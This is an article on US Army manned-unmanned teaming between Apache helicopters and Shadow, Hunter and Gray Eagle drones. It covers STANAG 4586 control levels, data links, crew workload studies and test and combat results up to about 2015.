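# Manned-unmanned teaming in US military aviation, from Apache and Gray Eagle to Collaborative Combat Aircraft

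## What a crewed aircraft can hand to an uncrewed one

In manned-unmanned teaming (MUM-T), also called crewed-uncrewed teaming, the crew of one aircraft uses or directs an uncrewed aircraft during a mission. The crewed lead is either the crewed aircraft or the person aboard who directs the uncrewed one. The US Army has experimented with linking attack helicopters to reconnaissance drones since the early 2000s. The US Air Force, which came to the idea differently, is now buying Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that fight alongside crewed fighters. MUM-T covers both a helicopter pilot who only watches a drone's video and a fighter pilot who assigns an uncrewed jet a task and lets it fly itself.

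The Army wants drones partly because helicopters are noisy. Captain Jeff Meinders, who coached units at an Army training centre in Germany, wrote in the Army aviation bulletin *Aviation Digest* (2014) that even the distant sound of a helicopter sends insurgents running for cover among civilians. A drone can watch them while the helicopter waits out of earshot and beyond the range of their weapons, so the aircraft most exposed to enemy fire has no crew aboard. The crew of an AH-64E, the newest Apache attack helicopter, can control a drone more than 50 kilometres away, according to *Apache Manned-Unmanned Teaming Capability* (Van Riper, 2014).

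A drone can also carry its own missiles. The U.S. Army's *Aerial MUM-T reaches new heights at DPG* describes a test at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah in which an Apache pilot took over the sensor of a small drone, the Shadow, and used its laser to mark a target on the ground. A larger drone, the Gray Eagle, then hit the target with a laser-guided Hellfire missile fired from more than 15,000 feet above, so the Apache did not have to use one of its own.

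### Five decisions

Suppose an Apache crew is hunting for a truck that carries a rocket launcher, with a Gray Eagle some way ahead. The hunt involves several separate tasks: choosing which stretch of road the drone flies along, pointing its camera, judging whether a truck is the launcher or a farmer's vehicle, deciding to fire, and calling off the attack if a family walks into view or the drone runs low on fuel.

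Operating the uncrewed aircraft involves five decisions: where it flies, where its sensors look, what counts as a target, whether to fire, and when to break off. The helicopter crew can make any of them, but so can the drone's operators on the ground, a commander watching the same video in a distant command post, or software.

Real missions tend to split these tasks. In Aviation Digest, Chief Warrant Officer Frazee, an Apache instructor pilot, described a live shot on a range in Afghanistan in May 2014. The Gray Eagle's ground operators flew the drone and aimed its sensor, because an airworthiness restriction then barred Apache crews there from taking control of it in flight. The operators sent the target to the helicopter in a short set format. The Apache crew checked that the range was clear, identified the target for themselves and decided to fire. They launched one Hellfire from the helicopter,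 and it hit the target 19 seconds later.

### The five levels of interoperability

STANAG 4586, a NATO standardization agreement, provides the usual scale for describing such a split. It sets out common interfaces because each country's drones came with their own radios, control stations and message formats, so one unit could not easily use another's. It also defines five levels of interoperability (LOI), which describe how much access an outside user has to a drone. The table applies the levels in Edition 3 to a helicopter crew.

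| Level | What the crew sees | What the crew controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The drone's pictures and data at second hand, for instance through its ground station | Nothing |
| 2 | Pictures and data straight from the drone | Nothing |
| 3 | The state of the drone's payload, usually alongside the direct video | The payload, such as a camera or laser |
| 4 | The state of the aircraft itself | The flight path, but not launch and recovery |
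| 5 | The state of the aircraft during launch and recovery | Launch and recovery |

Level 2 gives a crew more than video. In the Afghan training that Frazee described, the Apache could store the positions of targets the drone was viewing and turn its own sight to where the drone's camera was pointing. The crews could at first try Level 3 only on the ground, and it took them several attempts. They had to establish the link and receive approval in the right order before the front-seat pilot could move the drone's camera.

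That approval reflects the standard's assumption that levels 3 to 5 are for users outside the unit that owns the drone, who receive control through a handover from one control station to another. According to MilitarySpot, a military news site, the Army's ground operator always has all five levels, and the Apache pilot requests a particular one.

Sources disagree on whether each level includes the ones below it. In a 1999 NATO briefing slide, preserved by the Federation of American Scientists as *Interoperability Levels*, each level from 3 upwards includes the one below. Edition 3 makes the levels independent, so a crew could control either the camera or the flight path without the other. It also allows a user to control a function without monitoring it, or the reverse. Army writers mostly still treat the levels as cumulative, using "level 4" to mean video, camera and flight path together.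 Some writers also extend the scale. European Security & Defence's *Manned Unmanned Teaming* (2019), for example, adds a "Level X" for one crew controlling several drones.

The scale is least clear about weapons. MilitarySpot says the Apache pilot can fire the drone's missile at level 3, whereas Frazee describes that level as video and sensor control. NATO's wording allows both readings because its definition of "payload" includes weapons as well as sensors. The terms "level 3" and "level 4" therefore do not, on their own, establish who may shoot. The levels also do not cover the decision that a truck is a target, which a crew can make from level 2 video or leave to somebody else.

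Even so, the U.S. Army (2026) still bases its drone control messages on STANAG 4586. Its newer interface specifications add autonomous behaviours and a handover process that lets one user handle several aircraft at once.

### What the data link does

Every level from 2 upwards needs a data link, a pair of radio terminals with one in the drone and one with its user. Commands travel to the drone, and pictures and status reports travel back. NATO allows the user's terminal to be on land, at sea or in another aircraft, so a cockpit can serve as a control station. US forces rely on a family of radios called Common Data Link. L-3 Communications supplied the equipment for the Apache, the Shadow and the Gray Eagle, according to *MUM-T operations on the U.S. Army's UAS roadmap* (Iriarte, 2016).

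A radio signal weakens as it spreads, so at twice the distance the receiver picks up about a quarter of the power. More demanding uses need a stronger signal, which limits them to shorter ranges. The crews in Afghanistan found that level 3 needed a much stronger signal than level 2 because it had to carry more data.

The high-frequency signals that carry video also travel in nearly straight lines, so hills and the curve of the earth block them. A common rule of thumb gives the radio horizon between two aircraft, in kilometres, as about 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are their heights in metres. Even over flat sea, two aircraft at 30 metres lose radio contact beyond about 45 kilometres. If one of them climbs to 4,600 metres, roughly the Gray Eagle's height in the Dugway test, the horizon moves to about 300 kilometres, and transmitter power or a ridge will usually limit the range first.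 A satellite relay can connect aircraft beyond the horizon but adds delay.

An enemy can also jam the link by transmitting noise on its frequency, and the weaker the signal, the less noise jamming it takes. The enemy may instead choose to listen, as Iraqi insurgents did in 2009 when they tapped the video feed of a Predator, an older Air Force drone. Air & Space Forces Magazine still lists long-range, high-bandwidth links among the main weaknesses of remotely piloted aircraft.

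When the link fails, the drone follows its lost-link behaviour, the actions its operators programmed for that case. It will "go stupid", in the magazine's phrase, and might fly a triangle until fuel runs low and then head home. Under the NATO standard, the operator selects these rules while planning the mission and chooses how much weight to give the aircraft's safety against the mission. The operator therefore decides before take-off whether the drone will break off, without knowing what it will be observing when the link fails.

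An uncrewed jet in the middle of an air battle probably can't safely circle and wait as a surveillance drone can, so designers have a strong reason to put more of the decisions into software on board. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the same rationale for autonomous weapons, which could operate where communications are poor or absent.

### Remote control, supervision and task command

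Under remote control, a person steers the aircraft continuously or nearly continuously. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008) uses "remote control" only when the operator can see the vehicle directly, and "teleoperation" when the operator works through its sensors. Everyday usage calls both "remote control". Both are a poor fit for a pilot who already has an aircraft to fly.

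Supervision takes less work because software handles the routine flying while a person monitors it and steps in when something goes wrong. Chris MacFarland of General Atomics, the Gray Eagle's maker, told Iriarte that teaming put a "very high pilot workload" on crews, and that the company wanted to build in "management by exception", with the crew acting only on problems.

With task command, the lead states what to do and leaves the uncrewed aircraft to work out how. *Optimization-Based Automated Tasking for Complex Multi-Drone Missions* (Mendes Pedro and Schulte, 2025) describes a task-command design for a German helicopter simulator. A task consists of a target, an action and any limits on carrying it out. The pilot picks a tactic from a menu, such as a simultaneous attack on several vehicles. Software selects the drones, divides the work among them and proposes a plan, which the pilot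 accepts, alters or rejects. The drones then carry out the approved plan and report back.

In an attack, the pilot also confirms that each target is a threat and, afterwards, that it is gone. The design drops both tasks for reconnaissance, where the pilot mostly marks a place to search. German Army pilots had not yet tested the system when the paper appeared, so it shows how a designer might divide the tasks but not whether that division would work under pressure.

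Systems also differ in whether they need a person's permission to act. A system with a human in the loop waits for approval before it acts, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. The Congressional Research Service ties both phrases to Pentagon weapons policy, where "in the loop" means that the weapon engages only targets a human operator has selected. A missile that guides itself after launch still meets that definition, because a person chose its target.

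It makes more sense to describe each decision as having a human in or on the loop than to describe the whole aircraft that way, as people often do. A drone could choose its own route while a pilot on the loop remained free to object, but still need that pilot's approval before releasing a weapon. Mendes Pedro and Schulte are stricter, since their pilot approves the plan as well as each target.

A pilot's approval can also be nominal, as when the pilot has only seconds to accept a plan and cannot see how the software arrived at it. Dudek and Schulte (2022), in *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments*, write that it is unclear whether a pilot keeps meaningful control once decisions move into algorithms that nobody can interpret.

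### What the scale leaves out

The levels of interoperability measure access to a drone's controls, not how much the drone decides for itself. NIST defines a level of control as authority granted to an operator, and a level of autonomy as the machine's capability to carry out its missions independently of human interaction.

Two old trials show how much the difference matters. McLaughlin (2013), in *Manned-Unmanned Teaming of Aircraft*, a literature search for Canada's defence research agency, lists a 2001 demonstration in which an Apache crew controlled a Hunter drone and its cameras for 76 minutes, directing it from one fixed point on its route to the next. In a 2004 trial in California, the weapons officer of an F-15 fighter gave mission-level orders in ordinary language to a T-33 jet standing in for a drone. Software turned the words into a problem for the jet's guidance system, which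 worked out the flying. McLaughlin rates both trials at level 4, although the Apache crew chose the route point by point and the F-15 crew left most of that to a computer.

McLaughlin also notes that NATO meant the levels for ground control stations and that people working on aircraft teaming borrowed them. They work well enough for the Army because a Gray Eagle has operators on the ground who can fly it, so the useful question is how much of their job passes to the helicopter.

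An uncrewed wingman for a fighter may have no such operators. *Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022), from the Mitchell Institute aerospace think tank, describes a hypothetical "missile truck", an uncrewed aircraft that carries extra missiles for a fighter formation. It would have to fly from take-off to landing without direct control by a remote pilot or the flight lead. The institute rates it on a different scale, which runs through full automation to autonomy. On NATO's scale, a flight lead who receives the missile truck's sensor data but does not control it has level 2, while an Apache crew that steers a Hunter by waypoints has level 4.

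## The Army's first helicopter and drone links, up to 2012

In an early Army program called Airborne Manned-Unmanned System Technology (AMUST), an Apache crew steered a Hunter drone from point to point. The Army had been developing tactics for such teams in simulators since about 1998, according to *Identifying Critical Manned-Unmanned Teaming Skills for Unmanned Aircraft System Operators* (Sticha, Howse and colleagues, 2012). In 2000 it moved to real aircraft at Fort Huachuca in Arizona, where a ground station transferred control of a Hunter to an Apache. Lopez reported in *Flight International* that the Apache crew sent the drone to scout the route, then kept it 10 kilometres ahead as a screen. The drone helped them identify targets 30 kilometres away.

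The Army thus began with level 4, control of both camera and flight path, and only later fielded the simpler level 2. According to *Hunter standoff killer team (HSKT) ground and flight test results* (Moreland, Ennis and colleagues, 2007), the drone was controlled by the co-pilot gunner, who sits in the Apache's front seat and runs its sights and weapons. The same person therefore steered the drone, aimed its camera, looked for targets and prepared to shoot. Project officials told Lopez that this took little effort. The next phase nevertheless added software to help the crew control the Hunter and to take over some routine work. It came from an earlier project, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, which helped with routes, navigation, radios and weapons.

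AMUST fed into a larger demonstration, the Hunter Standoff Killer Team. In the plan Lopez described, a commander in an airborne command post would use a Hunter or a radar aircraft to find moving targets, then order an Apache or a Navy F/A-18 to strike, so the choice of target would no longer be made in the cockpit. McLaughlin notes that in a 2005 test, a Black Hawk equipped as a command post sent target data to an F/A-18 and an Air Force F-15E. Boeing (2006) announced that flight tests at Fort Huachuca had demonstrated level 4 control of a Hunter. Later that year, Apache crews there fired their own Hellfire missiles while using the Hunter's laser to mark the targets.

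McLaughlin also lists two projects that divided the work differently. In December 2004, a small uncrewed helicopter, the Vigilante, fired four unguided rockets while an operator controlled it from a Huey helicopter flying nearby. A more radical design, the Unmanned Combat Armed Rotorcraft, would have had no dedicated ground station and would have planned its own mission in flight. A person would only have assigned its task and given final permission to fire. The Army withdrew its funding in 2005, before anyone had built a prototype.

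### Task Force ODIN

The Army took a much simpler arrangement to Iraq. Roadside bombs were killing many soldiers, and in August 2006 the Army set up Task Force ODIN, short for Observe, Detect, Identify and Neutralize. An Army engineer told Miles (2011), in *Task force targets human network behind IEDs*, that its purpose was to find both the bombs and the people who made and planted them.

The unit reached Iraq that October and received most of its aircraft there. In *Task Force ODIN Using innovative technology to support ground forces*, Army officers Ball and McCutchen (2007) describe a fleet that included Warrior Alpha drones with cameras, radar and lasers, and small crewed aeroplanes, some with analysts aboard. One aeroplane carried a system that let analysts trace an attack back to where it started.

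Teaming with helicopters began in February 2007, when the task force came under the 25th Combat Aviation Brigade. Drone crews and analysts found and marked targets, which let the brigade's helicopters attack from farther away. *What are the Most Critical Skills for Manned-Unmanned Teaming?* (Stewart, Sticha and Howse, 2012) reports that helicopter crews sometimes attacked without seeing the target. In those cases, the crew launched the missile but relied on someone else's judgment about what it would hit.

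It is hard to tell how well this worked. Ball and McCutchen report more than 6,000 drone flight hours in seven months and describe "tremendous synergy" with the helicopters, but they do not say how many strikes took place or how many bombs were prevented.

The arrangement also relied heavily on drone operators whose training had not prepared them for it. The Army had moved its drones from Military Intelligence to the Aviation branch in 2003, yet the course for Shadow operators still concentrated on surveillance. Stewart and colleagues asked 18 experienced drone operators and five helicopter pilots to estimate how well new graduates would perform 25 teaming skills, on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated describing a target highest, at 4.26. Eight skills scored below 2, meaning most graduates would usually get them wrong. The lowest, at 1.91, was keeping munitions' flight paths clear of other aircraft.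 These are opinions about typical graduates rather than measured performance, but the pattern makes sense for people trained to watch and report.

### Drone video in the cockpit

Until 2008, drone operators told Apache crews over the radio what the drone's camera showed (Henry, 2008, *Apache Helicopter Pilots Get Visual Aid*), so ODIN's helicopter crews had to picture the target from a description. The Army's remedy was VUIT-2 (Video from Unmanned Aircraft Systems for Interoperability Teaming, Level 2). Its first demonstration, on 31 January 2008, sent live video from a Shadow drone to an Apache cockpit.

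Lockheed Martin's engineers finished VUIT-2 in just over ten months. The company told McHale (2009, *Apache helicopters shorten the kill chain by integrating unmanned aerial system video*) that they saved time by keeping the system separate from the helicopter's own electronics. An antenna on the rotor mast picked up the drone's signal, and a receiver in an equipment bay converted it to video. The crew saw the video with a map and the target's position, and could point the Apache's own sight at that position. A second radio sent the video to soldiers on the ground who had a portable terminal.

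That relay let a ground commander see the same target as the Apache crew and judge it before authorizing an attack. In the sequence Henry describes, the crew identifies the target on the drone's video, obtains clearance to fire, and keeps watching the video while it moves in. The crew could not move the camera, however, and still had to ask the drone's operator for a different angle.

The Army deployed VUIT-2 in combat in late 2008. Every Apache in a 24-aircraft battalion received the wiring and the ground link, but only nine received the equipment for watching drone video. In April 2010 the Army started on a successor, MUMT-2, which had a longer range and fed the video directly into the cockpit's own systems but was also limited to level 2. McLaughlin records a trial at Dugway Proving Ground in September 2011 in which Apaches, Kiowa Warrior scout helicopters and five types of drone exchanged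 video.

### The mast-mounted link

The Army needed a two-way link to send commands back to the drone, so it put one on the Apache Block III, the upgraded model that it later renamed the AH-64E. The equipment is called the Unmanned Aerial Systems Tactical Common Data Link Assembly, or UTA. It sits above the rotor in a doughnut-shaped housing identical to the Longbow radar's, and shares half its components with that radar, according to AIN's *Latest Apache Helicopter Controls Unmanned Aircraft*.

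The radar and the link occupy the same spot on the helicopter, so each aircraft can carry only one of them. The Army planned to give each battalion of 24 Apaches nine with the link, nine with the radar and six with neither. A crew that could steer a drone would depend on other aircraft for radar coverage. In 2012 the link worked only with the Gray Eagle, although the Army was testing a compatible Shadow.

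The link first flew in January 2009, when an Apache connected with an uncrewed Little Bird helicopter and displayed its video. By late 2011, a Block III had controlled a Gray Eagle's payload and flight path with both aircraft in the air. This may well have been the first time a drone was controlled from an Apache cockpit using equipment meant for regular service. Lockheed Martin's *LONGBOW LLC's Data Link Controls UAS from Apache Block III Attack Helicopter* (2011) presents it as the first such control of any kind, which cannot be right given the Hunter flights a decade earlier.

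The table shows who made each decision under these arrangements. The last column, on breaking off, is partly inference because the accounts seldom mention it. The ground station still recovers the drone at level 4, so it presumably kept the power to recall it.

| Arrangement | Where the drone flies | Where its sensors look | What counts as a target | Whether to fire | When to break off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
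| AMUST and Hunter trials | Apache gunner | Apache gunner | Apache crew | Apache crew | Apache crew; ground station recovers the drone |
| Task Force ODIN | Ground operators | Ground operators | Analysts or drone operators, with or without the helicopter crew seeing it | Helicopter crew | Helicopter crew for the attack, ground operators for the drone |
| VUIT-2 and MUMT-2 | Ground operators | Ground operators | Apache crew, with commanders able to see the same video | Apache crew, after clearance | Apache crew for the attack, ground operators for the drone |
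| Mast-mounted link | Apache crew at level 4, otherwise ground operators | Apache crew at level 3 or 4, otherwise ground operators | Apache crew | Apache crew, after clearance | Apache crew for the attack; ground station recovers the drone |

### Ten pilots in a simulator

The mast-mounted link let the gunner make two decisions that ground operators had been making. It was less clear whether a gunner would have time for them. The Army Research Laboratory had studied this in July and August 2007, before the link flew. In the study, reported in *AH-64D Apache Longbow Aircrew Workload Assessment for Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Employment* (Durbin and Hicks, 2009), ten Apache pilots flew ten simulated escort missions over a digital copy of the terrain around Bagram, Afghanistan.

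The pilots worked in pairs after two days of training. The pilot in the back seat flew the helicopter, while the gunner in front handled the sights, the weapons and the drone. A drone operator at a separate desk talked with the crew over an intercom and could fly the drone when the crew did not.

After each mission the pilots rated their workload on the Bedford scale, which runs from 1 to 10 and measures how much capacity a person has left for other tasks. At 3, the pilot has enough capacity for any additional task they would want to do. At 5, the pilot can no longer give additional tasks the attention they deserve, and at 10 the pilot has abandoned the main task. The Army required the Block III cockpit to keep the rating at 6 or below, and preferably at 5 or below.

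| | Gunner (front seat) | Pilot (back seat) |
|---|---|---|
| Crews' own ratings, with the drone | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Crews' estimates for similar missions without a drone | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Observers' ratings, with the drone | 4.9 | 4.3 |

All the averages met the requirement, and Durbin and Hicks concluded that the workload was tolerable. But while the crews rated the gunner as having enough spare capacity for extra tasks, the observers rated the gunner as having too little to give those tasks full attention. The observers' median rating for the gunner was 5, so at least half of their ratings were at or above the Army's preferred limit.

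Some of the gap may arise because the crews' figures average about thirty tasks, including easy ones, while the observers gave a single rating for the whole mission. But the crews also gave the escort mission as a whole a 3, so most of the gap remains.

The observers' ratings seem the better guide. Both observers were pilots with more than 3,000 flight hours each and long experience of attack missions, and their screens showed where the friendly and enemy forces were. Durbin and Hicks suggest that the observers noticed mistakes the crews did not know they had made, and say that observers also tended to give higher ratings than pilots in the laboratory's earlier tests. One observer came from the Apache program office and the other from the Army office for reconnaissance and attack aviation, so neither had an obvious reason to make the new equipment look difficult.

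An eye tracker recorded where the gunners looked. They spent 49% of the time on the display with the drone's video, 19% on the map display, 14% on the Apache's own sight and 6% looking out of the window. In the one comparison mission without a drone, the gunner spent 78% of the time on the Apache's sight and 2% looking outside. The drone's video therefore seems to have taken attention from the sight rather than from the window, although a single mission is weak evidence. The back-seat pilots, whom the researchers watched through a small camera, looked outside about three-quarters of the time.

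Busy gunners missed radio calls and let the Apache's own sight drift to the end of its travel. Some asked for level 4 control of the drone but never took it because they were too busy. The observers noted one gunner who had approval for level 4 but stayed at level 3 while believing he was steering the drone. They also recorded a crew that had control of the drone but let its camera drift without asking the ground operator to search for targets, so for a while nobody was directing the camera.

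Another crew managed better by dropping from level 3 to level 2, giving back control to reduce its workload. When its orders changed, the crew left the route search to the drone operator while the gunner prepared for the next task.

The crews also lost track of where the drone was in relation to the target. A laser-guided Hellfire homes on light reflected from the target, so a drone marking the target must stay within 60 degrees of the helicopter's line of fire. One crew fired three missiles outside that limit. Several crews flew close to or directly over targets that the drone should have let them watch from a distance, and one came under fire as a result. Durbin and Hicks attributed these errors to limited training and poor cues on the displays. The observers still counted all ten missions as successes, meaning that the crew completed most of its objectives without crashing or being shot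 down.

The pilots thought the drone's steep view from above made targets easier to find and its longer reach gave them more time to act. The gunners' ratings were lower with the drone than without it, by a statistically significant margin, but the figure for missions without it was the pilots' estimate from experience.

Durbin and Hicks caution that they had only ten pilots, little training time, few missions and a simulator running mixed software versions. They also note that pilots in a simulator know a crash cannot kill them. All missions were flown in daylight. More practice would probably have lowered the workload, while darkness and real danger would probably have raised it, so the study does not show how busy a trained crew would be in combat. Its evidence that a gunner can hold control without using it is stronger, because the observers saw this happen.

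### The tests of 2009 and 2012

Soldiers tried the new controls in November 2009 during a limited user test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Apache pilots in Iraq could already watch drone video, and the Army now wanted to see them control a drone's payload and flight path as well, according to Shephard Media's *Apache Block III Aircraft Tests New Technology*.

Two Block III Apaches flew with an aircraft standing in for the Gray Eagle drone, and the team completed nine of 12 missions. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, judged in its fiscal 2010 report that the drone gave crews a better understanding of the battlefield from a safe distance, but it did not explain the three failures. The Army's mission-planning tools could not produce a flight plan for the drone. DOT&E asked the Army to improve the procedure for starting the link and to test with a real Gray Eagle as soon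 as possible.

In the initial operational test at Fort Irwin, California, from 16 March to 13 April 2012, five Block III Apaches and five older Block IIs flew 28 missions against a mock enemy force, supported by a single Gray Eagle. The testers varied the Apache model, the type of mission, daylight or darkness, and whether the crews had drone support. The Block III crews had trained for three weeks, much longer than the pilots in the simulator study. AIN reported that only two of the five Block IIIs carried the mast-mounted link, so the evidence on controlling the drone came from very few aircraft.

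DOT&E found that when Apache Block III teams had live drone video containing useful intelligence, they spotted targets and fired Hellfires from farther away than Block II teams, and succeeded more often. It did not publish separate figures for the drone's contribution. The Block III also had stronger engines and better rotor blades, so the drone can't be credited with all of the improvement.

Crews consistently connected to the Gray Eagle and received its video, but they had some trouble gaining and keeping control of its sensor. Senior Army officers were more positive, telling AIN that the gunners controlled the drone easily and that only the tactics needed work. Both accounts can be true if the controls were easy to use whenever the link held. When the link dropped, the crew could no longer point the drone's camera, whatever level of control it had been granted. The Pentagon approved full-rate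 production of the remanufactured Block III in August 2012, but DOT&E still asked the Army, in its report for that year, to find out why the link kept dropping.

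## Apache and Gray Eagle in combat and in testing, 2013–2019

By 2014 the Army planned to depend on its drone link for much of its scouting, even though the link was unreliable. Breaking Defense reported that after budget cuts the Army could not afford a new armed scout helicopter or the OH-58D Kiowa Warriors it already owned. It decided to retire the Kiowa and have Apaches scout with help from drones, as part of a wider reorganization called the Aviation Restructure Initiative.

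### The plan to replace the Kiowa

Each combat aviation brigade lost its Kiowa squadron and gained a second Apache battalion. That battalion received three platoons of Shadow drones to keep the scouting role, according to Chivers's *When New Technology Outpaces Current Systems*. The Army also planned to give each division a company of Gray Eagles. The restructuring plan moved all of the National Guard's Apaches to the active Army, which caused a bitter dispute. The Government Accountability Office found that the Army's cost estimates ignored uncertainties about personnel, operations and readiness, according to Shephard Media's *GAO questions US Army aviation restructure*.

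The Army had some evidence that drones and helicopters worked better under one commander. In February 2012 a helicopter squadron with its own Shadow drones trained at Fort Irwin alongside a ground brigade that also had a Shadow platoon. Major Michael Humble, who coached aviation units there, wrote in Aviation Digest that the squadron's drone operators attended the helicopter crews' briefings, while the brigade's operators received one page with map references and a summary of the commander's intent. He judged the brigade's operators much less effective.

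During one night exercise, a mock enemy began shelling an outpost at 22:14. A Shadow drone found the mortar team 15 minutes later, and Apache crews still on the ground used its video to store the team's position. They reached the outpost at 22:35 and "destroyed" the mortar team within five minutes. But only two of the squadron's six Apaches could receive drone video. Humble also saw younger pilots become overloaded by the extra video, while older ones went back to familiar tactics when something failed.

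Steckler (2026), who joined one of the reorganized squadrons as an officer in 2016, writes in *Army Aviation's Wasted Decade* that the Shadow was a poor partner for the Apache. The drone took too long to launch, needed a solid runway, and could not fly in winds that Apaches handled routinely. It was also so loud that soldiers compared it to a flying lawnmower, which defeated much of the purpose of sending it ahead of a noisy helicopter. Some squadrons bound for the Middle East left their Shadows at home.

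Steckler thinks the Army chose the Shadow, which it has since retired, because it was familiar, available and cheaper than the Gray Eagle. He also blames the Army for treating drone crews as junior partners. Helicopter platoons had officers and warrant officers with flight-school training, while enlisted soldiers with much less training operated the drones. Steckler writes as a critic, but his own squadron had little reason for resentment, since it was named the Army's top aviation battalion in 2021, largely for its work on teaming.

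### One missile, from link-up to impact

Crews had more success with the Gray Eagle once they had rehearsed with its operators. The 1-229th Attack Reconnaissance Battalion, which took the AH-64E on its first combat deployment, rehearsed with them for a week in western Afghanistan before the live shot of May 2014. Chief Warrant Officer Frazee found that the Gray Eagle operators had never trained to link with an Apache. The operators also gave attack instructions in the nine-line format that Air Force jets use, while Apache crews normally used five lines. The two groups settled on five lines and practised the following sequence.

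1. On the way to the target area, the Apache crew exchanges a shortened check-in with the drone's operators by radio and works out where the drone is.
2. The crew connects to the drone's data link, and the drone's video appears in the cockpit.
3. The operators keep the camera on the target. The crew stores the target's position and turns the Apache's own sight towards it.
4. The operators read out the five-line brief, which covers the positions of friendly troops and the target, a description of the target, and any remarks.
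5. The operators mark the target with the drone's laser. A cockpit display shows the Apache crew the safety zone for a missile that another aircraft is guiding.
6. The crew checks that the area is clear, identifies the target for itself and fires, calling "Rifle" over the radio. The operators hold the laser on the target until the missile hits.

In this sequence the crew decides to fire, but the missile goes wherever the ground operators point the laser. That worried Chief Warrant Officer Frank Capri, who ran the Army's course for aviation gunnery instructors. He wrote in Aviation Digest that Shadow operators in ground brigades did not have to meet the gunnery standards that applied to operators in aviation units. Yet when an Apache fired from behind a hill, those Shadow operators might be the only people who could see the target. The Apache crew would still be responsible for what the missile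 hit. If the crew did not trust the operators, it would have to leave cover and mark the target itself.

### The first combat deployment

The 1-229th's 24 Apaches flew nearly 11,000 combat hours in Afghanistan between March and November 2014. Its commander, Lieutenant Colonel Pat Davis, told Breaking Defense that drones helped his crews in about 60% of the missions in which they fired directly at a target. The crews mostly watched drone video of the places they were flying into. They steered a Gray Eagle's sensor less often and controlled its flight path only in training before the deployment.

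Davis gave the figure after a media breakfast held by Boeing, the Apache's manufacturer, and did not define "helped". The figure shows that drones were often present when the battalion fired, but not how many attacks would have failed without them.

The airworthiness restriction that kept crews at level 2 in flight partly explains the gap between watching and steering. The Army lifted the restriction about halfway through the deployment, and the battalion began level 3 training in mid-July. The crews had also had little chance to practise at home. They received 40 hours of classroom instruction and 18 hours in a simulator, but their brigade had no Gray Eagle nearby with the right link, so their experience of level 4 was probably in a simulator.

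The pairings were often improvised. "It all depended on who showed up," Davis said. Sometimes a helicopter and a drone linked up when both were already over the target area, and sometimes a drone happened to be nearby. The crews also worked with ScanEagles, Shadows, Predators and Reapers, but coordinated with those by radio.

The AH-64E's mast-mounted link could not receive the video signals that most other drones used, although the older AH-64D could. Chivers, an officer in another Apache battalion, the 1-101st, called this a significant step backwards. His battalion asked for the older receivers to be added to its new helicopters and took them to Afghanistan in spring 2015. Its crews still needed six weeks of practice before they used video from an Air Force Reaper to respond to an enemy rocket or mortar attack.

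Video alone could be very useful if everyone had prepared. In Zabul Province, AH-64D crews from another battalion watched suspected weapons caches through cameras on a tethered balloon. Captain John Bolton described in Aviation Digest how command post staff watched one cache for nearly six hours before two men on motorcycles came to dig up weapons. The ground commander decided to attack, and the Apache crew compared the video with the view through its own sight to confirm the target before firing. The response took less than 15 minutes. The unit launched more than 45 times for such missions.

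In a 2013 test at the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, a Gray Eagle sent video to an AH-64E more than 100 kilometres away, according to Van Riper. The crew used the video to direct artillery onto a target without leaving its assembly area. The test demonstrated the link's range well, but the crew only had to watch the drone's video.

Davis did not think drones had made scout helicopters obsolete. He said a crew at the scene could see, smell and hear what was happening, but he also valued the distance drones let the helicopters keep.

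### Why crews left the flying to the ground

Lieutenant Colonel Ed Vedder, who commanded the first battalion to demonstrate AH-64Es teaming with Gray Eagles, found the drone easy to control from the cockpit. A pilot drew a route on the map, asked the ground operator for level 4 control, and sent the drone along the route once the operator granted it. Vedder said his pilots were comfortable after eight hours in a simulator and four hours of live training (Vergun, 2014, *Apache-UAV teaming combines 'best capabilities of man, machine'*). Even so, the pilots usually let the ground operators fly the drone because the operators did it so well. Another pilot said that ground operators were less easily distracted.

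Cole Milstead, who trained Gray Eagle soldiers, reached a similar conclusion in Aviation Digest. He thought the drone's commander on the ground should nearly always control the flight path, because so many other aircraft and artillery shells used the same airspace. He also preferred to leave the camera with the operator beside that commander. Few of the soldiers he trained liked the idea of handing control of either to an Apache crew.

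Milstead did see cases where an Apache crew should take control of the drone. A mountain might block the ground station's signal, or the unit might have more drones in the air than ground stations to fly them. Jamming might cut the satellite link, or the link's delay might make a moving target hard to hit. The crew might also struggle to follow a spoken description, such as "the white taxi" in a street full of white cars, and find it quicker to point the drone's camera themselves.

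In these cases, cockpit control is a backup for when the ground crew cannot do the job. This is consistent with how the 1-229th used it and with the 2007 simulator study, in which busy gunners sometimes did not use it.

### Who could fire the drone's missiles?

Sources disagree about which level of control over a drone includes its weapons. Breaking Defense described level 4 as letting an Apache crew steer a drone and launch its weapons, while AIN and Vergun put weapons at level 3. A reference guide by the Association of the United States Army (AUSA, 2013) defined level 4 as receiving video and controlling the payload and flight path, with no mention of weapons. Smith, a sergeant who wrote training for Apache mechanics, was ambiguous in *The Apache's Sidekick*. He called level 4 "full control" apart from take-off and landing, but wrote only that crews could "monitor" information about the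 drone's weapons.

The best evidence that Apache crews could fire a drone's missiles comes from Vedder, who had commanded crews who used the system. He said that an Apache pilot could launch the missiles and direct them. But DOT&E's *Lot 4 AH-64E Apache Attack Helicopter Follow-on Operational Test and Evaluation Report* (2014) says only that an Apache crew could receive a Gray Eagle's video, store targets, use its laser and reposition it. It does not list firing the drone's missiles. Aviation Week's *Gray Eagle Extends Apache's Reach* describes remote weapons release as a capability the Army hoped to add eventually.

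The interface standard most likely allowed a weapons command, since NATO counts weapons as payload, but the Army had probably not made firing a normal function of the helicopters it fielded. Vedder may have been describing something his pilots did in a simulator. Davis reported no case of an Apache crew firing a drone's missile in Afghanistan, where his crews did not use level 4.

Army doctrine did not settle who releases a drone's missile when the drone is working with an Apache. Captain Meinders wrote in 2014 that units had received the equipment with little doctrinal guidance. The head of the Army's aviation doctrine division described level 4 as control of "flight path and payload", which could be read either way. The Army's later field manual, *FM 3-04* (2020), lists teamed attacks and independent drone attacks as separate options for striking deep behind enemy lines, but this distinction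 does not settle the question either.

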